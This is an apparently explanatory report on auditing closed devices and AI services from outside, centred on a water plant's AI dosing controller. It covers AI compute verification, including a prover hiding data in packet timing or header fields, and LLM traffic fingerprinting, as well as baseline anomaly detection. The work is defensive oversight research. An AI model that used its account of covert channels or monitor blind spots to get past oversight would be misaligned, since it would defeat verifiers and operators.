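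*WattsUpDoc* (Clark, Ransford and colleagues, 2013) tested whether power use alone could reveal malware on devices whose owners could not install antivirus software. The two devices were a pharmacy compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and a computer that controls equipment in an electrical substation. Both ran a version of Windows XP.

The researchers put a small resistor in the power outlet's circuit and measured the voltage across it 250,000 times a second. They divided the recording into five-second samples and reduced each one to 18 numbers, such as the average power and the energy in ten frequency bands. They then trained machine-learning classifiers to distinguish normal samples from those recorded while the device was infected. The method required no changes to the device, but the researchers needed recordings of it while infected.

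| Device | Accuracy on malware seen in training | Accuracy on new malware | Share of new infected samples caught | Share of alarms on new malware tests that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy compounder | 94.4% | 88.5% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Substation computer | 99.5% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 98.3% |

These results look better than they would in daily use, because most of the test samples came from infected devices. The percentages imply that only about 20 in every 100 compounder samples were normal. The system wrongly flagged about five of those 20, a false alarm rate of roughly 26%. A healthy compounder produces 720 five-second samples an hour, so it would cause nearly 190 false alarms an hour. The equivalent rate for the substation computer is about 4%, or nearly 30 false alarms an hour. Combining many samples before raising an alarm would probably help, but Clark and colleagues did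 not report results for that.

They also limited their claims to ordinary malware, since an attacker who knew about the monitor could design a program to evade it. WeLiveSecurity (2015) later reported that two large US hospitals would be the first to try the system.

WattsUpDoc detects extra programs, but a device's usual program can produce a bad dose while running normally. Many neural networks perform the same number of calculations for every input, so a wrong answer may use almost exactly as much power as a right one. Power monitoring seems more promising for detecting that the vendor has replaced the model, because a larger network would run for longer or draw more current. However, the compounder's pump raised total power use by more than 30% in tests, which suggests that a motor on the same supply could hide a small change in the processor's power use.

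More recent work uses these signals for other purposes. PowerFuzz, the bug-finding method, shows that power use can guide tests on embedded processors, but it does not show that an operator could recognise a bad decision during normal use.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes monitoring AI chips in data centres with sensors that detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers. The plan uses these sensors to reveal hidden communication and relies on network records to identify what the chips computed.

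### Recording everything and recomputing it later

Cankaya's working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies AI risk. The paper is part of a plan to verify international agreements on AI. Under the plan, a company or government that runs a data centre (the *prover*) would declare which AI models it uses, and a *verifier* would check the declaration without seeing the prover's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the equipment that would capture the evidence.

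The check would have four steps:

1. Network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves the group of AI computers.
2. A device computes a *hash* of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some records at random. The prover has to produce the original data, and its hashes must match the earlier ones.
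4. A secure computer runs the declared model again on the recorded inputs. If the outputs do not match, the declared model may not have produced them.

Random sampling reduces the number of records an observer has to check. If an undeclared model produced 1 in 100 of the records, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The prover could still try to hide information in the timing of packets or in spare header fields. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would adjust the timing and replace those fields with random numbers that both sides help generate. An optical splitter on the verifier's line would let the prover confirm that only hashes leave the building. The scheme depends on guards and inspections to ensure that no other cable or radio link exists. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration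 device in a few months, but they leave recomputation to other research.

Recomputation needs a copy of the model and a calculation that gives the same result each time. Results can differ even when nobody is cheating, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. AI chips perform many additions in parallel and may not always do them in the same order. Language models also often choose words partly at random, so an exact replay needs a record of those choices.

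The dosing controller's computations might be easier to replay than a data centre's. Small embedded models often use whole-number arithmetic, which does not have this rounding problem, and the plant could store every reading and pump command in very little space. But the plant has no copy of the model, and the vendor could change it in an update. If the controller's decisions depend on earlier readings, a replay would also have to start from the same internal state. The plant also has no encryption keys for the controller's link to the vendor, whereas the prover in the data-centre plan can supply the keys for any encrypted traffic.

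The plant can record the sensor readings and commands on its own. If it also computed a hash of the record each day and deposited the hash with an independent party, nobody could alter the record later without detection. The vendor, or a laboratory with the vendor's permission, would then have to run the exact model version from that day on the saved readings. If the output matched the recorded commands, that would show that this model could have set the dose, but not that the dose was safe, because a faulty model would repeat its mistake in the replay.

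## What encrypted traffic reveals about an AI

TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, hides the content of a message but adds only a small constant to its length (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025). Researchers have shown that message lengths, together with other traffic metadata, can reveal which AI model is answering and what kind of task it is doing.

### Why a streamed answer has a rhythm

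A language model generates its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, because it uses the earlier tokens to calculate the next one. Many services *stream* the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading immediately.

Suppose the formatting and encryption around each token add 100 bytes. If each word is one token and includes the space before it, "The dose is high" crosses the network as four messages of 103, 105, 103 and 105 bytes. An observer who knows the overhead can subtract it and get the length of every word, though not the letters.

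The time between messages depends on how quickly the model computes. A large model generally takes longer per token than a small one on the same hardware. Two models also rarely answer a question in the same words, so their sequences of message lengths differ.

Traffic from a product that returns one finished result has much less of a timing pattern. When a clinic sends two retinal images to IDx-DR, an observer would probably see a large upload, a pause and a reply, and could measure little beyond the sizes of the upload and reply and the length of the pause.

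### From packets to a classification

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how much an observer can infer from such traffic. Their method has five steps:

1. The observer records the time, size and direction of every packet. The researchers left out network addresses, which would have made the task easier.
2. The observer cuts the recording into separate interactions, such as one question and its answer. The researchers assumed that this step always succeeds.
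3. A program turns each interaction into *features*, which are numbers that summarise it, such as the average packet size or the longest pause. The researchers calculated 176 features and dropped eight that never varied.
4. The observer trains a classifier on interactions whose correct labels are already known. The researchers used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees.
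5. The classifier assigns one of the same labels to each new interaction.

The most useful features described *bursts*, unbroken runs of packets in one direction. For example, if a service replies to a user's question with packets of 120, 124 and 118 bytes at 0.40, 0.43 and 0.46 seconds, the reply is a burst of three packets that contains 362 bytes and lasts 0.06 seconds.

Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 60,000 interactions by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 models. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarising and writing code. They also recorded teams of two to five AI *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools. They report the results mainly as balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers for each label, averaged over the labels.

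| What the observer infers | Possible labels | Accuracy of random guessing | Figure in the abstract | Figure in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| The category of the prompt | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4%, from replies only |
| The task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the agents communicate |

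The figures in the last column are safer to rely on because the paper describes the experiments behind them. The paper also gives two counts of the agent runs, 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the description of the method.

Burst features alone identified the model 94.2% of the time. In a separate test, the total volume of the reply identified it only 23.1% of the time. Picking out one of ten equally likely models takes log₂(10), or 3.32, bits, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that burst sizes provide 3.02 of them. An observer can therefore tell the models apart mostly by how the service divides a reply into messages.

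This also means the fingerprint belongs to the whole service. Two of the models were built on the same network, Qwen3-14B, but one had extra training in science. The classifier correctly identified 100% of the interactions with the original and 96.7% of those with the retrained version. Most of its errors came from confusing two models with different architectures.

### How far the results carry over

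The classifier chose from a closed list of ten models, so it would have given any other model one of those ten labels. Accuracy fell as the list grew, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with twenty. The observer also needs labelled recordings of every candidate, which an outsider could make only by using each service.

The researchers ran downloaded models on their own server and captured the packets at the first point on the network where an observer could see them. The timing would be noisier on a commercial service, because many customers compete for its computers and its replies may cross several networks.

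The fingerprint also became less reliable when the model's settings changed. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A classifier trained at one temperature was right 93.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 75.0% and 88.8% at other temperatures. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy to 69.5%.

McDonald and Bar Or tested commercial services, which answers part of the objection about self-hosted models. They collected encrypted traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. On their main measure, where 100% is perfect and about 50% is guessing, the best score for each model ranged from 71.2% for one from Amazon to 100% for one from Mistral. They projected that if about one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic, then for 17 of the models an observer could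 find a fifth of these conversations without a false alarm. They extrapolated this from test data in which the topic was much more common, and they advise interpreting it conservatively.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents instead of plain chat. Its system, AgentPrint, divides a traffic recording into short time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each one. A neural network then looks for patterns in the counts. For example, an agent that generates an image sends a text description, pauses, then sends a large burst of data, while a text-only conversation produces much more even traffic.

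AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false identifications. The researchers also ran a harder test that included agents not on the list. This test is closer to the position of an operator, who cannot know every system that a vendor might use. The median score for the listed agents stayed above 0.80, compared with more than 0.85 when all the agents were on the list.

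### When the observer is the operator

All three papers study privacy attacks, in which an eavesdropper wants to learn what a stranger is doing. The operator of a closed device often knows what it asked the device to do, but it wants to know whether the system behind the device still works as before.

Some of the monitoring is easier because the operator can see each packet's destination and can label its own recordings, since it knows when staff used the device. It also has only one device to compare with its own past. But it has no recordings of the vendor's other models, so if the vendor replaces the model, the operator can notice a change but can't identify the new model.

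Suppose a hospital has a bedside device that answers spoken questions with a model in the vendor's cloud and streams the replies. Staff could ask the same ten questions every morning and record the traffic. If the usual gap between messages has been 20 milliseconds for months, then rises to 45 milliseconds and stays there, the vendor has probably changed something. It may have replaced the model, moved the service to slower computers, or changed the model's temperature setting. The hospital can use the recordings to find the date of the change and ask the vendor what it did then.

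The answers themselves provide a separate check. *Black-box fingerprinting*, the subject of *AdaptPrint* (2026), identifies a model from its replies to queries. The hospital could use this method because staff can hear the answers, but it would not work on the dosing controller, which accepts no queries.

The plant could still use timing to investigate whether the controller's model runs on the device. If packets from the vendor arrived about once a minute, at times unrelated to the doses, the chance of one arriving in any particular two-second period would be about 1 in 30. Coincidence would therefore be implausible if a packet from the vendor arrived within the two seconds before each of 20 dose changes. The vendor's server would probably be setting the doses, unless a shared timer triggered both events. If the controller instead sent a packet after each change, it might only be reporting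 the change.

Privacy protections can make this kind of monitoring harder. After McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to streamed messages. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Other services send several tokens together, which hides the length of each one. *NetEcho* (2025) examined defences in seven kinds of deployment and found that information still leaked. An operator could probably still learn something from the traffic, but would have to collect new recordings each time a vendor changed its defences.

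### What smart televisions send

Researchers have also audited smart televisions, which are closed consumer products. Many use *automatic content recognition*, which captures what is on the screen, reduces it to a short fingerprint and sends this to a server that matches it against known programmes. Manufacturers use the results to target advertising. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) audited this feature on Samsung and LG televisions in the UK and the US without decrypting any traffic.

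The researchers connected each television to the internet through a computer that recorded its packets. They then used the television in six ways for an hour at a time, including watching broadcast channels, streaming Netflix or YouTube, and displaying a laptop's screen over HDMI. They used DNS lookups, which convert a service's name into a numerical address, to select the traffic going to names containing "acr", short for automatic content recognition.

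In the UK, the LG television exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes with its recognition server during an hour of broadcast television, but only about 265 kilobytes while idle. It exchanged about 4,300 kilobytes while serving as a display for another device over HDMI, so recognition apparently continued even when the owner was using none of the smart features. During Netflix or YouTube, it exchanged the same amount as when idle.

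The LG television contacted the server every 15 seconds and the Samsung every minute. According to the manufacturers' documents, LG captures the screen every 10 milliseconds and Samsung every 500 milliseconds. Anselmi and colleagues inferred that the televisions send the captures in batches, which would mean about 1,500 captures in each LG message and 120 in each Samsung message.

Opting out stopped all traffic to the recognition servers, but logging out of the user's account made no difference. The manufacturers' own free streaming channels produced heavy recognition traffic in the US but not in the UK. An owner could therefore check from outside the device whether a privacy setting had an effect, and could find that the same brand behaves differently in another country.

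This method depends on the vendor using a separate, recognisable server. Côté (2026), in *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, repeated the exercise for the review site RTINGS, using a mirror port on 15 televisions, streaming boxes and monitors. Côté could clearly isolate recognition traffic only on Samsung, LG and Sony products, where turning the feature off stopped the traffic or changed it dramatically.

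On the others, Côté could not separate recognition data from software updates and other background traffic. Traffic from a TCL television showed no obvious change in destinations, volume or timing when the setting changed. Côté could not tell whether the television had ignored the setting or had obeyed it while sending other data to the same servers.

Some products let auditors see much more. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) describes an audit of apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset, in which researchers installed their own security certificate on the headset and marked it as trusted. A laptop between the headset and the internet could then decrypt the traffic. The water plant cannot install a certificate on a sealed controller.

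### Smart speakers that wake by mistake

A smart speaker listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and should send audio to the vendor only after hearing it. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often speakers activate without hearing it. They placed seven speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, twice in the US and twice in the UK, for a total of 536 hours. They found up to 0.95 false activations an hour.

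They had three ways to detect an activation:

- A camera recorded when the light on each speaker came on.
- A computer recorded the speaker's network traffic and looked for peaks that could be audio.
- Amazon and Google let users see a list of the activations stored on their servers.

When any of these indicated an activation, the researchers searched the show's subtitles for the wake word within 20 seconds before or after it. If the wake word was missing, they counted the activation as false.

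To recognise audio in encrypted traffic, they first recorded each speaker for a week while nobody used it. They then asked it a short question at least 135 times. From these recordings they took B, the highest rate at which the idle speaker sent data to the relevant servers, and A, the lowest peak rate during any question. They set the threshold halfway between the two:

X = (A + B)/2

| Speaker | Highest idle rate, B (KB/s) | Lowest peak during a question, A (KB/s) | Threshold, X (KB/s) |
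|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 |

Traffic volume can reveal when a smart speaker has activated if the speaker sends more data during a question than while idle. The HomePod sometimes sent far more data while idle, so no threshold could separate the two states, and the activations detected from its traffic had almost no overlap with those the camera recorded. Traffic and camera detections agreed completely for the Google speaker, and they agreed on 94.6% and 97.6% of false activations for the two generations of Echo Dot.

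The camera footage and the vendors' records matched for at least 96.4% of activations. But four false activations captured by the camera were missing from the vendors' records, and in three of them the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Either the records were incomplete or the vendor had not stored those recordings. Dubois and colleagues considered the cases too rare to indicate a significant risk of secret recording.

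Combining the methods revealed these gaps. The vendor controls both the light and the list of recordings, so a fault in its software could affect either. Sending audio from a speaker over the internet always produces traffic, but the traffic alone may be ambiguous.

In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues replayed the passages that had caused false activations three months earlier. Some passages that had activated an Echo Dot in both original rounds now did so in fewer than a quarter of the replays. They suspect that Amazon's system had adapted to the voices or the dialogue, but could not confirm this from outside.

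### The behavioural twin

The audits began with products whose functions were publicly known. It is harder to tell whether an unfamiliar device uses AI at all. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) considers this problem for office laptops, where employees may run AI agents without permission.

A script could contact a language model every five seconds and run commands on a laptop. If an ordinary online service, such as a catalogue of software packages, replaces the model, the script makes the same connections and runs the same commands but no longer uses AI. Canale and Soulis call the two programs *behavioural twins*.

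Canale and Soulis divide what an observer can see into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes when connections occur and which kinds of program start which others. Identity covers names and addresses, including those of the remote service. A detector that uses only behaviour cannot distinguish an AI agent from a harmless program that behaves the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the harmless program. Canale and Soulis conclude that a detector must use the identity of the remote service to tell the two apart.

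The test of the argument used one Windows laptop, 12 synthetic agents, three other pieces of AI software and nine harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins of agents. The whole set ran five times, and a program counted as detected if a detector flagged it in most runs.

Two simple rules flagged programs that had an internet connection and had also started a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. One rule caught nine of the 12 agents and the other caught ten, but both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool, considers both a program's behaviour and the identity of the remote service it connects to. It caught all 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

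The test is too small to show how well the tool would work in an ordinary office. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 74% to 100%. The tool caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the tool after seeing its earlier mistakes on some of the same examples.

The operator of a closed device would lose most of the signals that Agent Detector uses:

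| Signal | Available from outside a closed device? |
|---|---|
| Which program opened a connection | No |
| Which commands and other programs it started | No |
| Installed software, settings and past activity | No |
| AI software in memory, or a model running on the device | No |
| Address of the remote service | Yes |
| Name of the remote service | Sometimes, from unencrypted DNS lookups |

An IP address is enough to identify an AI service when the company reserves a range of addresses for it, as Anthropic does. Many other services share addresses with unrelated websites, so the observer also needs the domain name. Agent Detector gets the name from the laptop's cache of recent DNS lookups. In the test, entries in that cache expired within five minutes. An outside observer recording network traffic could keep the lookups indefinitely, but could read them only if the device does not encrypt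 them.

The timing of encrypted traffic could help identify an AI agent when names and addresses do not. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the traffic from a streamed answer may distinguish a real agent from ordinary automation. Their test could not measure this because its synthetic agents used invalid access keys and never received an answer from a model. They also object that traffic analysis needs a recording point and cannot identify the program or user responsible. These objections matter less for a closed device with its own cable, because the operator already knows which machine sent the traffic.

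Knowing which remote service a device contacts may reveal less about the dosing controller than about a laptop. The controller's encrypted link goes to its vendor, whose server could only store the sensor readings or could pass them to another company's AI model. The plant would see the same address in both cases. If the vendor's server waited for the model to finish and then returned a single number, the plant would also have no streamed answer to recognise.

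## Baselines of normal behaviour

The water plant cannot read what the dosing controller sends to its vendor, but it can notice when the controller starts to behave differently. To do this, it needs a *baseline*, a description of the device's normal behaviour to compare with its later behaviour. A departure from the baseline is an *anomaly*, which may or may not be harmful. There are three kinds of baseline, and the plant could build all of them.

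| Baseline | Source | Example for the dosing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | A list of permitted behaviour | The controller may contact only the pump, the vendor's server and the plant's clock |
| Learned | Recordings of past behaviour | The controller usually contacts its vendor once a minute |
| Physical | A calculation of how the process should respond | A dose of 2 milligrams per litre should give a reading of about 1.8 downstream |

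### Listing what a device may do

*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines a standard internet format for declared baselines, published as RFC 8520 and usually known as MUD. A manufacturer uses a MUD file to list the network connections that a device needs. In the specification's example, a light bulb may need to reach one remote-control service but has no reason to contact a printer or a news site.

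A device that supports the standard sends a web address when it joins the network. A program called the MUD manager downloads the file from that address and turns the list into rules for a nearby switch or router. If a device cannot send an address, the network administrator can assign one to the device's switch port. The plant could do this for the dosing controller if the vendor had published a file.

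Many vendors may not have done so. *BehavIoT* (Hu, Dubois and Choffnes, 2023) found that none of the devices in its smart-home laboratory had adopted the standard four years after the standard was published. The plant could write its own list from the manual instead. The list would allow the controller to send Modbus commands to the pump, open an encrypted connection to the vendor's server and get the time from the plant's clock, and any other traffic would be an anomaly.

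Such a list would expose a controller that started scanning the plant's network, but not an overdose, because a command for twice the usual chlorine goes to a permitted pump over a permitted protocol. Lear and colleagues designed the format mainly to protect devices from the network. They call the manufacturer's entries "not directives, but suggestions", and the local administrator decides the final rules. The plant can therefore add stricter rules, such as a maximum value for the register that holds the pump rate. To check that value, it would need a monitor that reads Modbus, because the basic MUD format covers connections and not the values sent over them.

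### Predicting the sensor reading

A physical baseline starts from the process that the device controls. For the water plant, a simple version is:

predicted reading = (pump rate ÷ flow) × share of chlorine that survives the journey

With the plant's usual figures and a 10% loss before the sensor, this gives (1,000 ÷ 500) × 0.9, or 1.8 milligrams per litre. The monitor has to use the pump rate and flow from 20 minutes earlier, when the water left the pump. If the flow doubles, the water reaches the sensor in only 10 minutes.

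The monitor then subtracts the predicted reading from the measured one to get the *residual*. A typical detector compares the residual's size with a threshold, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) explains. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, computers that control physical processes.) If the sensor reads 1.3, the residual is −0.5, which may mean that the pump is delivering too little, the water is dirtier than usual or the sensor is failing.

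Engineers have to estimate the 10% loss from the plant's measurements, and it changes with temperature and water quality. This is manageable for one pipe, but according to *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), accurate physical models become hard to build when a system has many connected parts. Engineers can instead train a neural network on past sensor data, although the result is then partly a learned baseline.

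A small residual also doesn't prove the readings are genuine. According to *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), an attacker who knows the system well can supply false readings that imitate its normal noise. An extra sensor may expose the deception, but adding one is often difficult and expensive.

### How BehavIoT learns from encrypted traffic

BehavIoT, the system that Hu and colleagues built, learns a baseline without decrypting traffic or changing any device. They tested it on 49 household products, including cameras, speakers, light bulbs and a fridge, in a laboratory furnished like a studio flat. It works in five steps:

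1. A computer at the internet gateway records the packets and groups those with the same addresses, ports and protocol. It starts a new group whenever there is a gap of a second or more. For each group it notes the destination, the timing and 21 measures of size and timing.
2. The software looks for regular messages to each destination. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into repeating cycles, suggests possible intervals. The software then shifts the record by each interval and checks whether it still lines up with itself. One smart plug, for example, contacted its vendor every 236 seconds.
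3. To recognise actions such as switching on a light, the researchers performed most of them at least 30 times and trained a classifier on the resulting traffic. Traffic that is neither regular nor recognisable as an action goes into a third category.
4. The software joins actions that occur within a minute of each other into sequences. From these it builds a *state machine*, a map in which each point is an action and each arrow gives the probability that one action follows another.
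5. The software scores new traffic against the regular intervals and the state machine.

There are three scores. For a message that should arrive every T seconds but last arrived T₀ seconds ago, the score is:

ln(|T₀ − T|/T + 1)

The researchers set the threshold at 1.61, which a message reaches when it has not arrived for five times its usual interval. The smart plug would therefore have to be silent for almost 20 minutes to reach it.

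The score for a single sequence of actions is 1 − ln(P), where P is the product of the probabilities along its path. A sequence with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores about 2.3. If the middle step has a probability of 0.01, the score rises to 6.4. The third score compares how often one action follows another now with how often it did in the past. This can reveal a speaker that keeps waking by mistake, even though each activation looks normal on its own.

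In five days of recordings with nobody using the devices, 99.8% of the traffic groups followed a regular pattern. The classifier identified 98.9% of actions correctly on the 30 devices used in this test. However, on 13 of 18 devices it treated opposite actions such as "on" and "off" as the same action, because their encrypted messages had the same size.

The researchers then let 40 people use 47 of the devices freely for 87 days. BehavIoT reported 177 significant deviations, or about two a day. Of these, 137 involved regular messages and 40 involved user actions. The causes the researchers identified included network outages, a malfunctioning hub and a camera that somebody had moved where it detected more motion. Another cause was a project in the same laboratory that activated a speaker 50 times in half an hour.

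These discoveries are useful, but the trial could not show how many faults BehavIoT missed, because nobody had a complete list of what went wrong. The system detected all the artificial deviations that the researchers inserted into other recordings, though real faults may be harder to detect than ones the researchers designed themselves.

At the water plant, the actions in the state machine could be changes in flow and dose. The plant can read the pump commands, so it could easily tell "on" from "off". If almost every past dose increase had followed a rise in flow, a dose increase at steady flow would get a high score.

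### Clustering each minute of traffic

*Detecting Behavioral Change of IoT Devices using Clustering-Based Network Traffic Modeling*, by Sivanathan, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman, describes a system that monitors devices through their network traffic. Every minute, it measures the average packet size and data rate of eight kinds of traffic over the past one, two, four and eight minutes, giving 64 numbers. It groups similar minutes from a training period into clusters and draws a boundary around the 97.5% of minutes nearest the centre of each cluster. The system treats any later minute that falls outside every boundary as an anomaly.

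A single unusual minute has little effect on the running score, which falls from 0.99 to 0.01 only after three hours of continuous anomalies and takes 24 hours of normal traffic to recover.

| | Hu and colleagues | Sivanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the baseline describes | Regular messages and the order of actions | Packet sizes and data rates in each minute |
| What training requires | A quiet period and labelled actions | A recording of normal use |
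| What an anomaly tells the operator | Which message is late or which sequence is unlikely | That this minute resembles no cluster from the training period |
| What it can miss | Different actions with identical traffic | Changes that leave packet sizes and data rates within the usual range |

In a test on ten devices, the clustering method flagged 92.0% of the minutes that contained attacks and 6.1% of normal minutes. It did worst when an attack resembled normal use. For example, for a motion sensor that regularly exchanged messages with a phone on the same network, the method caught only 13% of one type of flooding attack launched from that network.

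The clustering method is probably easier for an operator to set up because nobody has to label actions, but BehavIoT's alarms give engineers a better starting point for an investigation. The two papers used different devices and tests, so their accuracy figures don't show which method detects more faults.

### Performance outside the laboratory

*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 531 papers on recognising devices and their behaviour. Most of the datasets it lists come from laboratories, and it concludes that researchers have paid too little attention to whether the methods are practical to deploy. Most studies that recognise individual actions also start from hand-labelled traffic, but an operator may not know what an unfamiliar device is doing well enough to label its traffic.

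*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a classifier that was trained on three months of traffic from 21 types of device, then left unchanged for two years. Its F1 score was 0.974 at the start. Accuracy began to fall after about six months and partly recovered late in the second year. Recognition stayed good for six device types, declined for 11, and fell and then recovered for the other four.

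This experiment also took place in a laboratory, and its classifier was meant to identify devices rather than faults. A classifier that tells devices apart can miss abnormal behaviour in one of them. On a week of traffic from one camera, Sivanathan and colleagues' clustering model flagged 92.6% of attack minutes, while a classifier trained to tell ten devices apart flagged only 34.6%, because the camera's traffic under attack still resembled its own normal traffic more than that of the other nine devices.

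The choice of algorithm can also greatly affect the results. In *Unsupervised Baseline Clustering and Incremental Adaptation for IoT Device Traffic Profiling*, Alderman and Hastings (2026) clustered mixed traffic from many devices and measured how well the clusters matched the products. A method that looks for dense groups of points scored 0.78 out of 1. K-means, which Sivanathan and colleagues used, scored 0.02 because it put almost everything into one cluster. Sivanathan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each device its own model.

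None of these experiments involved an industrial controller. A dosing controller has fewer functions than a smart speaker, so its traffic may be easier to model, but its behaviour also depends on weather and water quality.

### What spoils a baseline

The most serious problem arises when the recording already contains the fault. If the plant records the controller that raises the dose whenever the flow rises, the baseline will include this behaviour as normal, and the overdose after a burst main in January will not trigger an alarm. The plant can reduce this risk by testing water samples throughout the recording period. The winter flushing test would also expose the behaviour.

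Seasons cause the opposite error. Cold water loses chlorine more slowly, so a monitor trained in summer may flag a correct winter dose as too low. A full year of recordings would help, but the plant needs protection before the year is over. The plant could start with a wide tolerance and narrow it as each season passes, or include water temperature in the baseline.

Some legitimate behaviour is too rare to appear in a short recording. Hu and colleagues found that Amazon's speakers checked for updates every 24 hours or more, too infrequently for a five-day recording to establish a pattern. If a controller enters a maintenance mode at random about once a month, a one-month recording has a 37% chance of missing it, and a three-month recording has a 5% chance. Engineers can trigger the modes they know about, but the vendor may not have documented every mode.

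A vendor update can suddenly make a good baseline obsolete. Sivanathan and colleagues monitored a Dropcam security camera that went offline in early December 2016 and returned on Christmas Day. Its score then fell to the minimum and stayed near there throughout January. The camera was still sending packets of the same size to the same server, but new firmware, installed automatically when it restarted, had cut its upload rate from 1,896 to 1,120 bits a second.

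A device whose model keeps learning on site may change without any update. Suppose the dosing controller's average dose creeps up by 0.1% a day. A monitor with a fixed baseline and a 5% tolerance raises an alarm after 49 days. If the monitor also keeps learning, by comparing each day's average dose with the average over the previous 30 days, the difference never exceeds about 1.6%, and the dose would double in 23 months without an alarm.

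Continual updating can reduce accuracy even when nothing is wrong. Alderman and Hastings tested a clustering method that could add a new device in a fraction of a second. Afterwards, its accuracy on the earlier devices was 0.71, which they describe as a measurable trade-off.

### When to rebuild

If an operator never rebuilds its baseline, legitimate changes will cause so many alarms that staff may start to ignore them. But rebuilding after every alarm makes the monitor treat faults as normal. Suppose the controller wrongly doubles the dose to 4 milligrams per litre, the monitor raises an alarm, and an engineer assumes that the vendor has sent an update. The engineer records two more weeks of data and rebuilds the baseline, so the alarm stops while the overdose continues. If the vendor later corrects the fault, the return to a safe dose will set off a new alarm.

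The Dropcam case shows a better order of events. The researchers inspected the traffic by hand and confirmed the firmware update before they retrained the model on two additional weeks of data. The score then returned to normal. At a plant, confirming the update would not be enough, because an update can itself introduce a fault. An operator could use this procedure:

1. Keep the old baseline running, and save the traffic and sensor readings from before and after the change.
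2. Look for a cause outside the monitor. Ask the vendor about updates, read the maintenance log and check whether other equipment changed at the same time.
3. Measure the device's effects independently. The water plant would test samples over several days, at both high and low flow.
4. Rebuild only if the cause is known and permanent and the effects are acceptable. For a temporary cause, such as a server outage, keep the old baseline. For a rare but legitimate mode, add that mode and leave the rest alone. If nobody can find a cause, treat the alarm as an unresolved fault.
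5. Record new data from the whole range of normal operation, not just from the periods that caused alarms.
6. Compare the new baseline with the very first one as well as the latest, so that a series of small changes cannot add up unnoticed. A named person should then approve it.

Azizi and colleagues provide some evidence for the fifth step. Their classifier's F1 score over two years averaged 0.917 when they retrained it only on traffic that a detector had flagged as unusual, and 0.965 when they used randomly chosen traffic. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random approach used almost four times as many labelled examples, but they also found that the flagged examples covered only some of the new behaviour. In a separate test with equal numbers of examples, random selection scored 0.897, compared with 0.885 for choosing the cases the classifier was least certain about.

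Lear and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for declared baselines, in which the MUD manager requires an administrator's approval when a manufacturer's file changes. Otherwise, a manufacturer could add a destination to its list of permitted connections, and the operator's monitor would accept it automatically.

While the plant records new data after an update, it has no reliable learned baseline. It can still use its declared list and physical prediction, but it should test the water more often until the new baseline is ready.

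### Usual behaviour can be unsafe

The main objection to baselines is that they describe usual behaviour, which may not be safe. If a controller has given excessive doses since installation, those doses will match its learned baseline. A correct response to a rare emergency will also look like an anomaly. Recording for longer does not solve the problem, because it only makes the description of usual behaviour more precise.

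A physical baseline partly answers the objection, because its prediction does not depend on the controller's past behaviour. But a bad command does not show up in the residual if the water responds to it as predicted. If the controller doubles the dose, for example, the predicted reading rises from 1.8 to 3.6 milligrams per litre, the sensor reads 3.6, and the residual is zero.

The plant therefore also has to compare the prediction with a safety limit. If the limit at the sensor is 3 milligrams per litre, the monitor can identify the overdose as soon as the controller sends the command, 20 minutes before the water reaches the sensor. People have to set that limit using knowledge of chlorine and health, because recordings of the controller don't contain that information.

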